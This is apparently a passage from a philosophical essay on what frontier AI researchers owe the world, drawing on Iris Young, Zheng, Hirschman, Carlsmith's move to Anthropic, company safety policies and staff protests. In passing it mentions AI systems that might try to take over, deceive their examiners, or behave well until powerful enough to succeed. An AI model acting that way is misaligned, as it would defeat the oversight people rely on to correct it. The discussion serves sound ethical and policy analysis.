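Premise 3 is too strong. Young holds it because nobody can reform a global industry alone, which is plainly true of clothing. In AI, a single researcher might discover a method that made the systems much safer. Others would have to adopt it, which might take some persuasion, but it would be odd to say she had not met her responsibility because she worked on mathematics instead of organizing with others. Public joint action is the usual way to change an unjust structure, and probably the best way for most people.

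Premise 4 is true only of someone who leaves alone and says nothing. If half a pretraining team resigned together and demanded an independent audit before they would return, their withdrawal would be collective action, much like a strike. A single resignation can also be political if it is meant to persuade others to join. Coxon's public appeal to his former colleagues passes Young's test, even if it changed little.

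### Three ways the story could go

Suppose Ruth resigns, signs the usual papers, tells her friends she needed a change and becomes a school teacher. She has given up a lot of money to avoid taking part in something she thinks is wrong, and we can admire her for it. But by Young's standard, she has done nothing about the race. Her colleagues don't learn why she left, so those who share her doubts have no reason to think anyone else does. If she later regrets her silence, she can still act, but her knowledge of the company's plans will soon be out of date.

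Now suppose she leaves, contacts other former employees, and campaigns with them for a law requiring outside tests before large training runs. She is then doing what Young asks, even if she doesn't lead the group or become well known, and even if the law doesn't pass. Joseph Rotblat did both, leaving silently first and campaigning publicly later.

In a third version, Ruth stays. On Young's argument, staying earns her no credit by itself. If she does the data work and worries about it but signs nothing, she resembles the Germans who disapproved in private and kept going to work. The comparison goes no further, because the Nazis' crimes were incomparably worse than anything her company has done. But staff can also act politically without leaving, as Alex Turner did with his petition and the three Anthropic employees did when they backed Coxon.

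A researcher who stays and organises may be better placed to change a structure than one who has left. Marin criticises Young for treating political action as something people do from outside a structure, as members of the public who can only persuade. Marin argues that people can change structures because of the positions they hold in them. They can disrupt a structure in a way that no outsider can, by declining to do what their positions normally require. Robin Zheng also connects responsibility for injustice with the social roles people already have.

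If this is right, Ruth may be most effective if she refuses the data work but stays in her job for as long as the company lets her, because she can't refuse anything once she has left. Her manager would have to deal with the refusal, and colleagues who had assumed that everyone agreed would see that she did not.

Yet leaving also puts a researcher in a position to influence others. Marin observes that American students who campaigned against sweatshops were effective partly because the public saw college students as respectable and knowledgeable. A researcher who has just given up a high salary gets a similar hearing, because people assume that she knows the subject and has nothing to gain. She will probably lose this advantage within a few years, as her knowledge goes out of date and more people leave.

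### Power, privilege, interest and collective ability

Young saw that her model would make nearly everyone responsible for many injustices at once, and that nobody could work on all of them. So she proposed considerations to help people decide where to put their effort. In the 2003 lecture these are connection, power, privilege and interest. The later article and the book replace connection with collective ability, presumably because connection is already what makes a person responsible.

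*Power* means influence over the process. Young advises people to concentrate on the injustices they are best able to affect, which for Ruth surely means AI and not housing. It is less clear whether she should keep her job. If she resigns, she loses access to the people who will decide about the next model, and nobody at the company has to answer her emails, but she can criticise it to journalists and legislators without asking permission. Young adds that powerful people often benefit from leaving things as they are, so less powerful people who can reach them have to put pressure on them. A senior researcher is well placed to do this, but her position helps only if she uses it.

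*Privilege* is different from power: well-off home buyers gain from the housing market but can't do much to change it. Young thinks that people who gain from an unjust structure have a special responsibility to help correct it, even though they are not necessarily to blame for it, because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. After five years on a frontier company's pay, Ruth could live on her savings while she campaigned, which the cook in the canteen could not do. That remains true after she leaves, so people who have become rich from capabilities work don't meet this responsibility just by resigning.

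*Interest* means what a person stands to gain from change. Young expects the victims of an injustice to have the strongest interest in ending it and often the best understanding of how it works. Garment workers, for example, know things about their factories that shoppers don't. With AI, billions of people have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but the people who understand the systems best are mostly paid to build them. Ruth has as much reason as anyone to want to survive, but she also owns shares that rise in value when the company does well. Leaving and selling them would remove that conflict. If she stays, she should at least allow for the possibility that the money is affecting her judgement.

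*Collective ability* means belonging to a group that can already act together, such as a union or a church. Young's example is the student campaign against sweatshops in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The students pressed their universities, which sold branded clothing and had far more influence over manufacturers than individual buyers did. Many universities then supported independent monitoring of factories. Researchers at a frontier company share offices, internal message boards and an employer that would find it hard to replace them all at once. A researcher who leaves loses most of these advantages unless she joins a group outside, and if the worried staff leave one by one, those who remain find it harder to organise.

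Beck finds the parameters vague, as Young herself conceded, and points out that they can conflict. For example, the people with the most power and privilege often have the least interest in change. In a case like Ruth's, power alone can count both for and against leaving, since she would lose power inside the company and gain some outside it. Young doesn't say how to weigh the parameters, so two careful people in Ruth's position could apply the same four and reach opposite decisions.

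The parameters do at least help to distinguish individual cases. A researcher who sits on the committee that approves releases, and whose colleagues listen to her, gives up a lot of influence by leaving. Another researcher gives up almost none if he has no say in what the company does and is forbidden to speak publicly, but knows a dozen former employees who are drafting legislation.

### Whether the companies are simply to blame

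Young developed her model for cases in which no one in particular is to blame. A housing market involves millions of people, but only a few companies train frontier models, and we know who runs them. Sandy would probably still be looking for a flat if five large landlords stopped raising their rents. But if the heads of the five leading AI companies agreed to stop training larger models, most of the work that worries Ruth would stop, at least until somebody else caught up.

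*What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown 2024) summarises the political theorist Maeve McKeown's division of structural injustice into three kinds. A structural injustice is *pure* if nobody intended or could foresee it and no agent can put it right. It is *avoidable* if people could foresee it and powerful agents could remedy it but fail to. It is *deliberate* if powerful agents actively keep it going because they benefit. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable and sweatshops as deliberate, so on her view neither of Young's two main examples is pure.

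McKeown's categories are not about AI either, but the race is fairly easy to place among them. It isn't pure, since the heads of the companies have described the danger. It is avoidable only if someone could stop it. Each company says that it can't, because its rivals would carry on. That may be true of one company alone, but it is a less convincing excuse for all of them together, when several of their leaders agreed in September 2026 that development should slow down. Governments could also impose a limit on every company within their borders. So the danger seems avoidable, at least in large part.

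Whether the companies are deliberately keeping the race going depends on why they continue. If a company's leaders honestly believe that the world is safer with them in front, they aren't continuing because the race benefits them. But that explanation becomes much harder to believe if they lobby against limits that would equally bind the rivals they say they fear.

Young discusses a similar excuse in the clothing industry. Factory owners say they can't pay more or install ventilation because a competitor would then undercut them. She has some sympathy with small subcontractors on the edge of bankruptcy, but notes that the big-name retailers usually make handsome profits. She also repeats a standard argument for labour laws, that minimum standards enforced on everyone let employers treat workers decently without losing business. Frontier companies resemble the retailers more than the subcontractors,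 because they have the money and influence to press for such standards. The argument for labour laws also favours a legal limit on AI development.

So the liability model applies to AI companies much more than Young's own examples suggest, and a critic could say that her own model is too lenient on them. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* makes a similar objection about the war in Iraq. It credits her model with directing Americans towards dismantling the system of military bases that contributes to such wars. But it argues that the model leads us to play down their culpability as a political collective for voting to continue the war when they re-elected George W. Bush. A company that decides to train a dangerous AI model makes at least as definite a choice as an electorate does.

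The social connection model is still useful. Young never meant it to replace blame, and she says that blaming the guilty does not absolve others. If a court punished one reckless company, its investors, chip makers and customers would remain, as would the incentive for another company to take its place. In the same collection as McKeown's chapter, Jude Browne proposes studying how injustices shift between being structural and being someone's fault. The AI race may already be shifting toward the second kind, as regulators and outside investigators make it easier to tell which company did what.

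### Leaving may still be required

If the company is to blame, Ruth may be complicit, and her responsibility to change the industry doesn't cancel her duty to stop helping. Young's argument shows at most that leaving is not enough, not that it is unnecessary, let alone that a researcher should stay.

Young does not blame people for taking part in unjust structures, but her reason doesn't extend to Ruth. As Beck reconstructs it, the reason is that nobody can avoid taking part. Sandy has to live somewhere, and everyone has to wear clothes. But nobody has to do pretraining research at a frontier company, and Ruth could find another well-paid job within a few months.

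Beck handles this better than Young does by separating *interactional* responsibility, which concerns how we treat people directly within existing structures, from *structural* responsibility, which concerns changing the structures themselves. Meeting one does not relieve a person of the other. A factory owner who campaigns for better labour laws must still unlock his fire exits. If training the next model would wrong the people it endangers, Ruth can't make up for leading the data work by arguing for regulation in her spare time. And if she resigns in silence, she has dealt with her own part in the wrong but has done nothing to change the structure.

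A researcher can also need to leave before she can act politically. If she has signed away her right to criticise the company in public, she may have to leave before she can speak, and some people won't believe a critic who still works there. In such cases leaving is the first step towards the political action Young asks for.

### When someone neglects the responsibility

Suppose that Ruth leaves in 2026 and, by 2031, has said and done nothing about the danger, or even thought about it again. On Young's view, Ruth had a responsibility to help change the industry, but this kind of responsibility does not involve blame. Young regards the two as different in kind, not in degree.

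Martha Nussbaum, who admired Young's work, objected that these two claims conflict once time passes. If Ruth had a responsibility in 2026 and neglected it without an excuse, then in 2031 we should be able to say that she was at fault. Otherwise it is hard to see what the responsibility required of her. Beck and several other philosophers agree.

Young anticipated part of this. She wrote that people should not be blamed for their attempts to put an injustice right, even if they fail, but that "we can and should be criticised for not taking action". Beck asks why this criticism can never amount to blame, and it is hard to find a good answer. Young's best defence is that her model gives people a lot of discretion. There are many ways to help change an industry, so nobody can blame Ruth for not signing a particular letter or joining a particular group. Beck accepts this but replies that we can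 still blame someone for doing nothing or far too little.

Young also had a practical reason for avoiding blame. A movement needs people to join it, but people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. Beck answers that whether blame has this effect is a question for psychology, and that softer language is better suited to people who don't yet know how they are connected to an injustice than to people who know and do nothing. Most AI researchers do know how they are connected. The Anthropic researcher in the online argument described earlier resented the criticism at first but then gave some ground.

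Young's worry seems most reasonable when applied to people who have already left. Someone who has given up her job and most of her income for moral reasons may react badly if activists tell her she hasn't done enough, and may want nothing more to do with them. That gives the activists a reason to be tactful, but it doesn't affect whether she is at fault.

Nussbaum's objection therefore succeeds, and it makes Young's view more demanding. Ruth can be to blame for what she fails to do after leaving as well as for what she did before. But she would not be to blame merely because her efforts failed. If she spent two years working with others for a law on outside testing, she would have done her part even if the legislature voted it down.

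## Changing one's work: safety research and safer employers

Ruth could try to meet most of her obligation by changing jobs. She could join her company's safety team and work on making models less dangerous instead of larger. Or she could go on doing pretraining research at a company she trusts more, as Jacob Coxon did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. But safety research can help a company build and sell more powerful models, and a company that is careful now may become less careful when its rivals catch up.

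### Joe Carlsmith's reasons

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team studying AI risks. In November 2025 he took a job at Anthropic. He defends the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, but concedes a great deal to people who would refuse such a job.

He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. He doesn't believe any developer has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence. The best plan he can describe is to get lucky, or to have weaker AIs solve the problem in time. He also doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the risk. The only good reason he can see for trying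 to build superintelligence now is that somebody else will build it otherwise.

His job is to help write the document that describes how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, sometimes called its constitution or spec. He gives some weight to the objection that an AI trying to take over the world would presumably disobey the document, so a better document wouldn't stop it. But he thinks a model could also do catastrophic harm by obeying badly chosen instructions. The document might also affect other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power, and he thinks his background suits him to the work. He also expects to learn a lot, after years of writing about AI companies from a distance.

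Carlsmith also asks whether he should help such a company at all. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it is unusually likely to do useful things that only frontier companies can do, such as studying dangerous behaviour in their own models and sharing the evidence. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that one should also consider what its staff would do instead. He is less sure of this judgement than he would like to be.

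But Carlsmith's decision doesn't depend on it. He accepts that a person who joins a harmful organisation usually strengthens whatever it does, but thinks a particular job can do enough good to outweigh that. He knows people doing safety work at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic, and they seem to him right to be there. This intuition won't persuade someone who thinks the company is wronging everybody on Earth. Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity offers a firmer defence. On their view, Carlsmith owes a justification because he knowingly helps a company do something that he thinks a wiser world would forbid. He could give a good one if he contributes little to the danger and reduces it a lot.

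Some people who fear AI think that everyone who shares their fear should campaign from outside the companies to halt its development. Carlsmith supports a coordinated halt, but he replies that it would mainly give people more time for safety research, which somebody has to do, and that people inside the companies can help to bring a halt about. He doesn't think Anthropic should shut down on its own now, because some of its competitors would keep going regardless, but he can imagine a time when it should stop competing.

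He also says what would make him leave. Anthropic agreed that he could write freely about AI, but he needs its approval to write about his own work there. If he can't do roughly the public writing he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. If he decides that joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for a more useful job. These conditions depend almost entirely on his own later judgement, which his employer may influence. He names no event, such as a failed safety test or a broken promise, that would make him resign. Anyone in his position would do better to write down a few such events before starting.

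One reader thought Carlsmith's essay fully justified *not* working at Anthropic, and wanted him to campaign for an international treaty. On Carlsmith's own premises, a treaty would be worth more than a better constitution for Claude. But one more campaigner may not make a treaty much more likely, and Carlsmith may be better at philosophy than at lobbying.

Carlsmith began contributing to a frontier company when he took his job, whereas Ruth already contributes and would contribute less if she moved to safety work. So if his reasons are good enough for him, similar reasons should be good enough for her, provided her new job is as far from capabilities work as she thinks.

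### Accepting shares

Anthropic pays its staff partly in company shares. In an online discussion of the essay, someone asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting them. The questioner argued that a person whose work bears on whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by concluding that it isn't.

Carlsmith agreed that this is a real conflict of interest. If Anthropic dropped out of the race, staff who held shares could lose a lot of money. The shares might therefore bias someone's judgement about a danger, or give her a selfish reason to ignore a danger she had judged correctly. He said that refusing the shares would do much to solve the problem. He planned to accept them anyway, partly because he could donate the money and partly because he wanted security, freedom in his later career and perhaps money to raise children. He would keep thinking about it and might give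 them up later.

An Anthropic employee in the same discussion, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, said they had never noticed the money affecting what they argued for inside the company. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had reason to doubt this, but thought that friendships, status and the fear of upsetting people were much stronger influences.

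The pledge helps less than it may seem to. An employee who plans to fund good causes still wants the shares to rise, and may act on that wish more readily because it isn't selfish. Another participant pointed out that owning shares might make a warning more persuasive inside the company, because a colleague who argues for a pause would lose money from it too. Outsiders, however, are more likely to trust someone who owns no shares.

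Carlsmith mentioned a better arrangement, in which safety staff are paid the same total in cash. If they gave up their shares without compensation, their jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and some good researchers would choose capabilities work instead. With cash, Ruth would lose no pay if she persuaded the company to cancel a launch, unless it fired her for doing so. But she would still hold the shares she earned in five years of pretraining work, so she would have to sell those too.

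### The argument for a more careful company

Ruth might prefer to keep building models, but for a better employer. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic because they think having the company at the frontier does good, though they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are wrong. The Anthropic researcher who saw about a 25% chance of having made a terrible mistake reasons this way, and believes that capabilities work at other AI companies is probably quite bad for the world.

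Their argument is that somebody will build dangerous AI in any case, so it is better for careful people to build it first. We can write the change that one researcher makes to the chance of catastrophe as

δ − p(R − C)

where δ is the risk she adds by making the whole industry hurry, and p is the amount by which she raises the chance that the careful company finishes first. R is the risk of catastrophe if a careless company finishes first, and C is the risk if the careful one does. C has to include the danger from rivals who carry on after losing. If the careful company builds a safe system in May and a careless one builds an unsafe system in June, coming first has achieved nothing.

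Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of Ruth's work adds one in a million to the risk through haste and raises the careful company's chance of finishing first by one in ten thousand. In the race described earlier, where R was 25% and C was 18%, her work would lower the risk by six in a million. If the careful company were only half a percentage point safer than its rival, her work would raise the risk by one in two million. On these numbers, her work lowers the risk only if the company is more than one percentage point safer than its rival.

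So Ruth's new employer must be more than slightly better than its rivals. It must really be more careful, its lead must change what they do, and its own pace must not speed up the race by much.

### Whether Anthropic is more careful

In November 2025 a critic posted a long list of complaints about Anthropic online. Some rely on anonymous sources, but several concern the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, and these are easier to check. In the 2023 version, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and to define tests for the next level of danger before training models at the current one. Later versions contained neither promise, and the critic says Anthropic did not announce either change at the time. In May 2025, a week before releasing its first model under stricter security rules, the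 company narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that run the model.

The critic also doubts that anyone could stop Anthropic's leaders from taking a risk they wanted to take. The Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors, but the critic suspects that the agreement setting out investors' rights, which is not public, may prevent those directors from dismissing the chief executive. This is a guess, but a safeguard that outsiders can't inspect gives them little reassurance.

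Anthropic's political record is mixed. It lobbied to weaken SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and asked that the state be allowed to sue developers only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. It argued that AI safety was too new a field for the law to prescribe best practices. According to the critic, it became less hostile to the bill after its staff objected.

Anthropic had also asked some departing employees to sign secret agreements not to criticise it. It has stopped using these agreements and says it will not enforce the old ones. Carlsmith thinks the agreements were bad, and that one co-founder described them misleadingly at first but later clarified.

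Drake Thomas, who works on pretraining at Anthropic, replied to a summary of the complaints. Thomas finds it extremely implausible that the leaders are conspiring to deceive their staff, partly because so many of the staff quit OpenAI in protest at such conduct. Thomas thinks it more likely that well-meaning leaders hold biased beliefs or overlook things. That is probably right, but it shouldn't reassure Ruth very much, because leaders who sincerely persuade themselves that each new risk is acceptable can be as dangerous as cynical ones.

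Another reader objected that the critic had called Anthropic "untrustworthy" without saying by what standard. But the critic does compare it with its competitors, and says they are even worse. If so, R is higher than C, as the argument for working there requires, but Ruth can't tell from the comparison how much higher.

Anthropic made a larger change to its policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out which safeguards a model would need at each level of capability, and included a commitment to pause. Firstpost reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would no longer keep that commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead provides for a roadmap of safety work, risk reports with rules for outside review, and recommendations for the whole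 industry. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May.

Anthropic says the new policy reinforces what has worked and makes its decisions more transparent and accountable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an employee giving personal views adds that the company could always revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. That is a reasonable defence against the charge that Anthropic broke a promise. But it also means the commitment was weakest in a close race, when Ruth would most want it to hold. If she had joined Anthropic in 2025 because it had promised to pause, she would have lost that reason within months.

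The risk reports still have some value, because outsiders can read the company's reasoning and find mistakes in it. Anthropic is probably somewhat more careful than its main rivals, but Ruth would be unwise to assume that it will stay that way under pressure.

### Whether its lead and its pace help

There is some evidence that other developers follow Anthropic. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly criticises the company's new policy but credits the old one with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop similar frameworks. He adds that California and New York then wrote the idea into law, in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Leaders of several rival companies also backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

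Yet Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because competition had grown, so its rivals were changing its behaviour too. Writing a safety framework is also much easier than giving up a race. C depends on what the losers would do after a careful company had built superintelligence, and nobody has direct evidence about that.

The evidence on speed is worse for Anthropic. Carlsmith acknowledges signs that early investors believed the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. He says that Anthropic was genuinely reluctant to do so, since it had taken costly steps to hold back, and that giving up this reluctance is different from breaking a promise. That may be fair to Anthropic, but it doesn't reduce the pressure its models put on competitors. In March 2024 the company described one of its models as pushing the boundaries of what AI could do, and by METR's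 estimate, it also sped up between 2025 and 2026. A leading company that does this very likely makes others hurry.

The argument is therefore weakest for someone like Ruth, whose work would directly speed Anthropic up. It is stronger for a safety researcher, who can benefit from the company's greater care while speeding it up less.

### Safety research that makes models more useful

Some safety research does add to the pace, though. A good example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a technique for training a model to behave as people want. People first compare pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is usually

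1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so an answer that scores two points higher than another has about an 88% chance of being preferred. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual, with these scores in place of an automatic check.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers. They may mark down one answer for explaining how to make a poison and another for ignoring the question, so the same training can make a model both safer and more helpful. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, suggest that RLHF and similar techniques were arguably crucial to making AI systems reliably useful, and so to their commercial success. That success helps pay for larger models. Polite, reliable chatbots may also lead the public and legislators to trust a company more than its plans for superintelligence warrant.

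Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too careful about side effects like these, though he sees arguments on both sides. A researcher can't reasonably avoid every discovery that might help a product. But Ruth can ask whether the product team would pay for her research even if it did nothing for safety. If so, the work would probably get done without her, and she would still be doing something close to her old job. Testing whether a model deceives its examiners is different, because customers won't pay much for the result and it might give the company a reason to stop.

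If Ruth moves to work of that second kind, she will mostly stop contributing to the danger and will use her skills to repair some of what she helped to cause. That may well be worth more than resigning in silence. But if she learns that the company is hiding a danger, she will still have a duty to warn people.

### Whether preventing accidents makes a ban less likely

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne raise a stranger objection to safety research. They describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientists may fail to make AI extremely powerful, or governments may ban research that would do so. If extremely powerful AIs arrive, they may have goals that let us live, or we may be able to detect and disable the ones that don't. AI destroys humanity only if all four fail, so we find the probability of destruction by multiplying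 their chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the probability of destruction is 6.25%.

Safety research improves the third and fourth chances, but it may reduce the second. In the philosophers' example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to stop AI research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the safety technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the world might have banned the research in time. The philosophers also think that people who could reliably control one system would probably be tempted to build a more powerful one that they couldn't control.

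Suppose that safety research raises the chance of detecting and disabling dangerous AIs from 50% to 60%, but lowers the chance of a ban from 50% to 40%. The overall risk falls only slightly, from 6.25% to 6%. If the chance of a ban drops to 35% instead, the risk rises to 6.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show that good safety research could do harm overall if it made people complacent.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might prove unnecessary. They also think accidents are unreliable warnings. A company can dismiss a small accident as a fault it has fixed, and a very large one may come too late. There may be no warning if a dangerous model behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed.

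In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they don't support causing or allowing accidents. They want people to work harder to make policy in response to the accidents that do happen. They add that a person allows an accident, in the morally relevant sense, when others would ordinarily expect her to help and she knows she could have prevented it. That description fits a safety researcher who stands by, so by their standard Ruth would have to prevent the accident if she could.

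Ruth could then tell people how close the accident came to happening. Safety researchers can help an accident have a political effect, as METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in probably did. A prevented accident could have a similar, though probably weaker, effect if the company lets its safety team publish what happened. Ruth should therefore ask for permission to publish near misses before she changes jobs. Carlsmith's agreement doesn't give him this freedom, because he needs Anthropic's approval to write about his own work there, and he would be most likely to learn of a near miss through that work.

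## Reforming the company from within

Ruth could instead keep her job and try to change what the company does, for example by getting it to commission an outside audit before it trains the next model. Her influence would depend on her position, her colleagues and, in part, her ability to leave.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman analysed this kind of influence in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called *exit*, or stay and press for improvement, which he called *voice*. When people leave, the organisation loses money or staff, but its managers don't learn what to fix. They can learn that from people who stay and complain, though complaining takes effort and managers can ignore it. Managers have more reason to listen if the people complaining might otherwise leave.

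If leaving is too easy, though, voice suffers, because the people who care most tend to go first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who most wanted good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost its most persistent critics, and public money covered its losses. A frontier company could likewise lose its critics and fail to improve if its worried researchers leave one at a time while investors keep funding it.

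Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, which gives them time to complain. It has to have a limit, because if Ruth's managers know that she will never leave, she has nothing to threaten them with.

Gehlbach, in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, models a game between an organisation's leaders and its members. Leaving involves a loss, and the leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that members will accept. Using voice also involves a loss, but it wins the members a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. Suppose Ruth and 19 colleagues will resign unless their company commissions an audit. Losing them would cost the company $300 million in delays, and the audit would cost $60 million, so the leaders should agree. But if a $5 million retention bonus would also keep all 20, the leaders would prefer to pay that, and the AI model would be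 no safer. The group therefore has to make staying conditional on the audit itself and be prepared to resign without it. If the group instead demanded a year's pause that would cost the company $5 billion, the leaders would let all 20 resign.

Hirschman also saw why people stay too long. A customer who switches soap brands can stop caring about the old one, but an official who resigns because her government may start a war will still suffer if the war comes, and she may worry that the government will behave even worse without her. The more dangerous the organisation becomes, the more certain she is that she must stay to prevent something worse, and Ruth could use the same reasoning to justify staying until the catastrophe happened.

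### Pushing the limits of a job

What Ruth can do from inside depends on her job. In *What is My Role in Changing the System?*, Zheng (2018) bases a theory of responsibility on social roles like this one. Young held people responsible for an unjust structure because their actions help to cause the injustice. Zheng argues that the structure consists of people performing their social roles, so anyone who performs one is part of it, whether or not her own actions change the outcome. If Zheng is right, Ruth can't escape this responsibility by pointing out that Sam would replace her.

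Zheng defines a social role as a set of expectations that a person faces because of her relationships with others, who reward her for meeting them and penalise her for falling short. These expectations always leave some details open, so a teacher, for example, has to decide for herself what a good teacher does. Zheng calls her answer a *role-ideal*. The teacher might ask which courses the school lacks, or how economic conditions affect her students' ability to learn, although her job description doesn't require it. When she acts on such questions, she pushes the boundaries of her role, and the people she deals with gradually come to expect something different from her and from themselves.

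Zheng is writing about racism, poverty and other forms of oppression, but the account is easy to apply to a frontier company. An infrastructure engineer is expected to keep the chips running and report faults. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Even without a new job title or a campaign, an engineer with a more ambitious idea of her job might keep asking what such traffic was, and write to someone outside her team if nobody could tell her.

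A team lead decides how people spend their time and helps decide who gets promoted. He can schedule a month of checks, credit people for finding faults that delay a launch, and let them turn down a task without damaging their prospects. He can also pass their objections to his superiors in writing, so that nobody can later deny having heard them.

A research director helps decide whether the company trains a larger model. She can insist on an audit, or ask the board to give somebody the power to overrule her. On Zheng's account she should use these powers, but she also faces pressure from investors and competitors that the engineer never sees. Zheng describes a dean who would like to help the faculty but has other administrators to satisfy. An open letter from the faculty gives the dean more room to act, because ignoring the faculty would then cause problems too. A letter from Ruth's team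 might help the director in the same way, because she could tell the chief executive that she can't run the project without them.

Zheng also thinks it often works better to remind people of their role-ideals than to accuse them of complicity, because accusations make them defensive. Frontier companies have made some public commitments that suit this approach. In its 2018 charter, for example, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that comes close to building human-level AI first, and to start helping that rival. An employee who quotes the charter is only asking her managers to keep the company's promise.

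One difficulty is that people disagree about what a good researcher does. Ruth's colleague, for example, may believe that a good pretraining researcher gets the most careful company to the frontier as fast as possible. Zheng accepts that the theory can't settle such disputes, but says it at least obliges people to have them.

Another objection is that some roles may be unjust in themselves. Zheng replies that being good in such a role can mean working towards a world in which nobody occupies it. That is a sensible aim for a researcher who thinks the race should stop, but it doesn't justify what she does in the meantime. A slave-owner who campaigned for abolition would still have had to free his own slaves. So Zheng gives Ruth a reason to use her position while she has it, but doesn't settle whether she may do the data work to keep it.

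### What staff pressure has achieved

The best-known success is the protest at Google in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

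Only about 5% of the workforce signed, but they were asking Google to give up a contract that was tiny by its standards and had brought it considerable bad publicity. The Pentagon carried on with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped the two promises from its principles. Google later went ahead with its new Pentagon deal despite Alex Turner's petition. The policy change won by the 2018 protesters lasted less than seven years because it rested only on Google's own promise.

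In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much more a nearly unanimous threat to quit can do. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

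The staff used this power to remove a check on the company's leader, which is roughly the opposite of what Ruth wants. They also had advantages that she would lack. Microsoft had promised them all jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving, and a planned sale of employee shares gave many of them a financial reason to want Altman back. People who threatened to leave because AI might kill everyone could hardly accept the same work from a competitor. Still, the episode shows that staff have power. If nine tenths of them refused to train a model, the company could not train it on schedule.

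More than 1,250 AI researchers signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026. In an online discussion the year before, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind had predicted that no more than about 50 employees of frontier companies would publicly ask for everyone, including their own employer, to be shut down. The letter doesn't refute that prediction, because it was about slowing development, which is much easier to support than a shutdown. But it did show worried researchers that many others shared their concern.

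Two months later, the heads of several frontier companies agreed that the pace was too fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and that Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The letter may have helped, but the break-ins and Coxon's resignation also happened between July and September, and any of them could have had more effect. The concession was modest because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, such evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

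Unions could give staff a more lasting way to press their employer than a letter. In spring 2025 about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join the Communication Workers Union, according to the Financial Times, partly because Google had dropped its promise about weapons. A union has a membership list, money and lawyers before a dispute starts. But British and American law mainly protects bargaining and strikes over pay and working conditions, so staff who struck to prevent a training run might have no protection. A right to refuse particular tasks for reasons of conscience is easier to present as a working condition, so it might be a better first demand.

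### What staff feel able to do

There is little research on how employees of frontier companies deal with their doubts. The closest evidence comes from ordinary technology firms. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) studied product managers, who coordinate the people building a product and decide what they work on next. The researchers interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries about how they used generative AI.

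In the survey, 77% said that it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like, and 37% complained of a lack of incentives. One interviewee explained that promotion depends on releasing products, so anyone who delays a release hurts a colleague's career. About 80% had nevertheless taken at least one step. The most common was protecting private data, which 47% had done. Only 25% had audited an AI tool, and 14% had tested one by attacking it. Smith and colleagues think that steps like these, and delaying a product, need money and support from management.

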